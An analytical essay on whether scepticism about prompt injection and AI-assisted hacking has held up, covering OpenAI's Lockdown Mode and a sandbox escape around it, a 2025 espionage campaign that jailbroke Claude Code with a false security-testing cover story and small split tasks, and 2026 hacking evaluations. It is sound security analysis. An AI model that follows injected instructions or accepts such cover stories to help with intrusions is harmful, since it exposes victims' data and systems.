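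Those attackers could try repeatedly and learn from each failure, unlike someone who sends a single email to a stranger. The defences were also mostly research proposals, and the models they protected are now old. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often an attack on a current product would succeed. It does show that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who studies it first. Rehberger's test of Claude Code supports the same conclusion, although it was not a prompt injection.

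The argument holds if "unsolved" means that no vendor can promise that its model will never follow an injected instruction. The falling success rate against Gemini suggests that vendors can still reduce the risk, although nobody outside Google knows what caused the fall. But even a low success rate can leave many victims when attacks cost almost nothing. If one injection in a thousand worked and an attacker emailed a million people whose assistants read their mail, about a thousand of them would lose data.

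### Limiting what an agent can do

A more dependable way to reduce the harm is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the model can do afterwards. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT, does this by turning off or restricting tools that could send data out, regardless of the model's output. Web browsing, for instance, uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. This should defeat ZombieAgent's method of spelling out data with links, because the attacker's server would never receive the requests.

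In Lockdown Mode, a stored page can still contain an injection and the model can still follow it, as OpenAI acknowledges in a passage quoted in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The user might get a false summary, for example. Connected apps are another gap because they may have network access of their own. Many companies can't work without these apps, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

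Researchers have already found a way around Lockdown Mode. When ChatGPT previews a web page it has written, it runs the page in a sandbox, a closed-off area meant to keep the page from contacting other sites. The security firm Check Point found that a pop-up window could escape the sandbox and send the conversation to an attacker. In the desktop app, the attack worked without a click. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, as reported in The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). In October another firm, Parameter Labs, described a separate flaw in the same preview feature that let an attacker take over a user's account through a shared chat.

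These were ordinary software bugs, such as the faulty permission that let the pop-up escape. A programmer can find and remove them, unlike a model's tendency to follow instructions. Limits on an agent turn part of the problem into one that security engineers know how to handle, but they still have to secure every way out.

They also make the product less useful. OpenAI tells users of *Lockdown Mode* to expect to lose some features, and considers the setting unnecessary for most people. For coding agents, Rehberger recommends a sandbox that restricts network access and excludes the developer's passwords and home folder. The agent still needs to download packages, so somebody has to choose which sites it may reach, and a bad choice leaves a way to send out stolen data, as it did in Google's Antigravity.

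## Has his scepticism about AI-powered hacking held up?

Attackers can also use coding agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Goodin's Ars Technica article about it included doubts from outside security researchers. How well those doubts have held up depends on which claim they concern. Even if models can now do such work, the campaign may have been less autonomous than Anthropic said, and few attackers may be using models this way.

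### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. An operator entered a target, and the attackers' own software split the attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude Code, which ran common open-source hacking tools. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also jailbroke Claude by telling it that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

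People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to move deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic puts their share at 10 to 20% of the effort, and Claude's at 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Even if the operator took ten minutes and Claude only one hour, the operator's share would be 14% of the total, so the estimate is plausible as a share of time. But Anthropic doesn't say exactly what it counted, and time is a poor measure of control, since the person doing a ten-minute review could call off the whole attack. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that Anthropic's website applied the 80 to 90%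 figure to the whole campaign.

Anthropic's evidence that Claude acted autonomously is mostly the speed of the operation. At its peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than anyone could type. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which suggests that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. This is good evidence that software was sending the requests, but weaker evidence that Claude was in charge, because the attackers' software kept track of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next. An ordinary script can also send several requests per second, although it could not judge which stolen documents would interest a spy.

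Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security firm Phobos Group, wanted to see logs. He asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when "the rest of us have to deal with asskissing, stonewalling and acid trips". Anthropic's account partly answers him. Claude rarely refused because the attackers gave it a false cover story and small jobs. It also hallucinated for them, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so they had to check its results. Tentler also treats the 90% as a success rate, when it is the share of the work that Claude did. Claude apparently still failed against most of its targets.

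His request for logs is harder to answer. Kevin Beaumont, who had found the flaw in Microsoft's Recall, objected that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. These are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic also didn't name the victims or the hacking tools. It says it notified the authorities and affected organisations, so they may be able to check its account, but the public can't.

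Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence, according to The Stack. Anthropic does benefit when people think its models are powerful, but LeCun worked for a competitor that released open models. Anthropic also published the failures that its critics later quoted, which it probably would have left out if marketing were its only aim.

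Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, calls the operation a hybrid and thinks existing scripts could have saved similar amounts of work. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, agrees that the attacks themselves were trivial but finds it alarming that an AI largely coordinated them.

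Some researchers went further and said that agents of the time could not carry out such an attack, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, which draws on Ars Technica's reporting. A later test partly supports them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after the campaign, averaged 16 steps without help, so a model from 2025 would probably have struggled to run a whole intrusion by itself. In Anthropic's account, people approved the main stages and corrected mistakes, so the model did not have to do this. But the company also called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", and outsiders still cannot verify this.

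### Other threat reports and AI-written malware

An AI company can read what a user asks its model but often can't see what the user does with the answer. Security firms examine what reaches the victim of an attack, so they have to infer whether an LLM helped to make it.

In October 2025, the security firm Volexity reported on a hacking group it calls UTA0388, which it believes has links to China. The group worked fast, ran a wide variety of campaigns and made some nonsensical decisions, from which Volexity inferred with high confidence that it used LLMs. Volexity acknowledged that no single clue was conclusive. Hurried or careless people also make nonsensical decisions. The Stack contrasts this report with Anthropic's because Volexity published technical details that defenders could use.

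OpenAI published more direct evidence in a report the same month. It saw suspected China-linked users write prototypes of command-and-control software, which lets an attacker send orders to infected computers. OpenAI described the prototypes as basic and comparable to malware of low to middling maturity. This shows that attackers used an LLM to write malware, but not that the malware infected anyone or did anything beyond a competent programmer's ability.

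On this evidence, there was good reason in 2025 to doubt that AI was producing a new class of malware. But the quality of AI-written malware is a poor measure of how useful AI is to hackers. The group in Anthropic's report used almost no custom malware, and the Nx attackers used AI tools to search for secrets, alongside conventional code.

Criminals were also using LLMs. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a scheme to steal personal data and extort the victims, in which the attacker got into networks through compromised remote-access connections and used Claude from there. Anthropic called this "vibe hacking" and said that people were still directing the operation. By Anthropic's account, the espionage campaign involved people less than this scheme did, which is the part outsiders find hardest to check.

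### What models can do in 2026

Goodin also covered Mozilla's use of AI to find security flaws in Firefox. Mozilla wrote in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that only a few months earlier, open-source projects had known AI-written bug reports mostly as "unwanted slop". In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, found 271 of them. One of the bugs Mozilla published had been in the browser for 20 years.

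Mozilla had tried older models, such as GPT-4, but they raised too many false alarms. The new system gives the model one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and has it write and run a test meant to trigger the bug. If the test doesn't trigger it, the system can discard the claim without taking up an engineer's time. This largely deals with the invented findings that had slowed the attackers in 2025, at least for bugs that a test can reproduce.

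Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Mozilla bases the rating on signs such as the type of crash and generally doesn't build an attack to check, so the rating doesn't show that each bug could be used to take over a computer. Firefox also runs web pages inside a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs to combine several bugs. Some of the published bugs let an attacker escape the sandbox, but only after another bug has given them control inside it. The logs also recorded many failed attempts to escape by a route that Mozilla had closed with an earlier change to the browser's design.

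Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The research group combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance in writing exploits.

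Epoch AI is less sure about finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already used several AI scanners, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla had already found many unknown flaws with Opus 4.6 and gives its own testing system much of the credit, which fits Epoch AI's caution.

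AISI's tests are closer to a real intrusion because the model has to complete a whole attack. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step network, in three of ten attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had built a route through it for the model to find. The network's successor, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no built-in route, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

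Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

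The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. All the runs also targeted the same network, so they show that the models could break into it reliably, but not how many others they could break into.

A test on real software produced more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation firm Irregular, reports how often the model could find and exploit unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

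These results are relevant to OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both Astra models for hacking ability, which AISI agrees with. OpenAI says a model can reach that level by producing working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is mainly evidence for the second criterion.

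A claim that AI agents can't carry out a multi-step attack without human input is therefore out of date. It was more reasonable in November 2025, but these abilities were already growing quickly. AISI measures them by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks nearly three times as long and the second nearly six times. Newer models have beaten those projections.

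### What attackers do with them

Real attacks have changed more slowly. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

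By November there was clearer evidence that criminals and state hackers were using AI. The FBI warned that both were using ARTEX, a free hacking tool released in July that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses. The agency said that in some intrusions the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

The European Commission confirmed that month that attackers had used AI in an intrusion it detected on 22 October. The attack reportedly disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll, for more than ten days. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, notes that the Commission did not name the tool. Politico reported that the EU's security team had identified it as ARTEX. In Martin's account, neither the Commission nor Politico established how much of the attack ran without a person,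 although the Commission's spokesperson called the campaign "AI-generated".

Martin (2026) reported on 24 November, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The article gives no count and no share of all attacks. Three weeks earlier, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, Martin (2026) wrote that experts saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws coming to light. Both reports can be true if attackers are using AI mainly to exploit old weaknesses, or to carry out attacks they would have made anyway.

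The NCSC's description is close to what the sceptics said a year earlier. None of the weaknesses were new, and the tools gave attackers no ability they couldn't have had before. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. It also finds the AI tools noisy and easy to detect, so it matters more that the Zero Energy test had no security team.

Other parts of the sceptics' case have held up less well. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise wrote in 2025 that AI helped a "TINY FRACTION" of attackers work faster and probably lowered their labour costs. Given the FBI's warning, that fraction no longer looks so tiny, and the lower costs matter more than Rudis suggested. An attacker who can search every system cheaply will find the forgotten password a person would have missed, even with an old method.

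Attackers may not need the strongest models for this. The NCSC attributes the lower costs partly to cheap open models and to people illegally reselling access to commercial ones. Open models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months on the AI Security Institute's hacking tests in 2025. The institute later found that the gap had narrowed, but cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.
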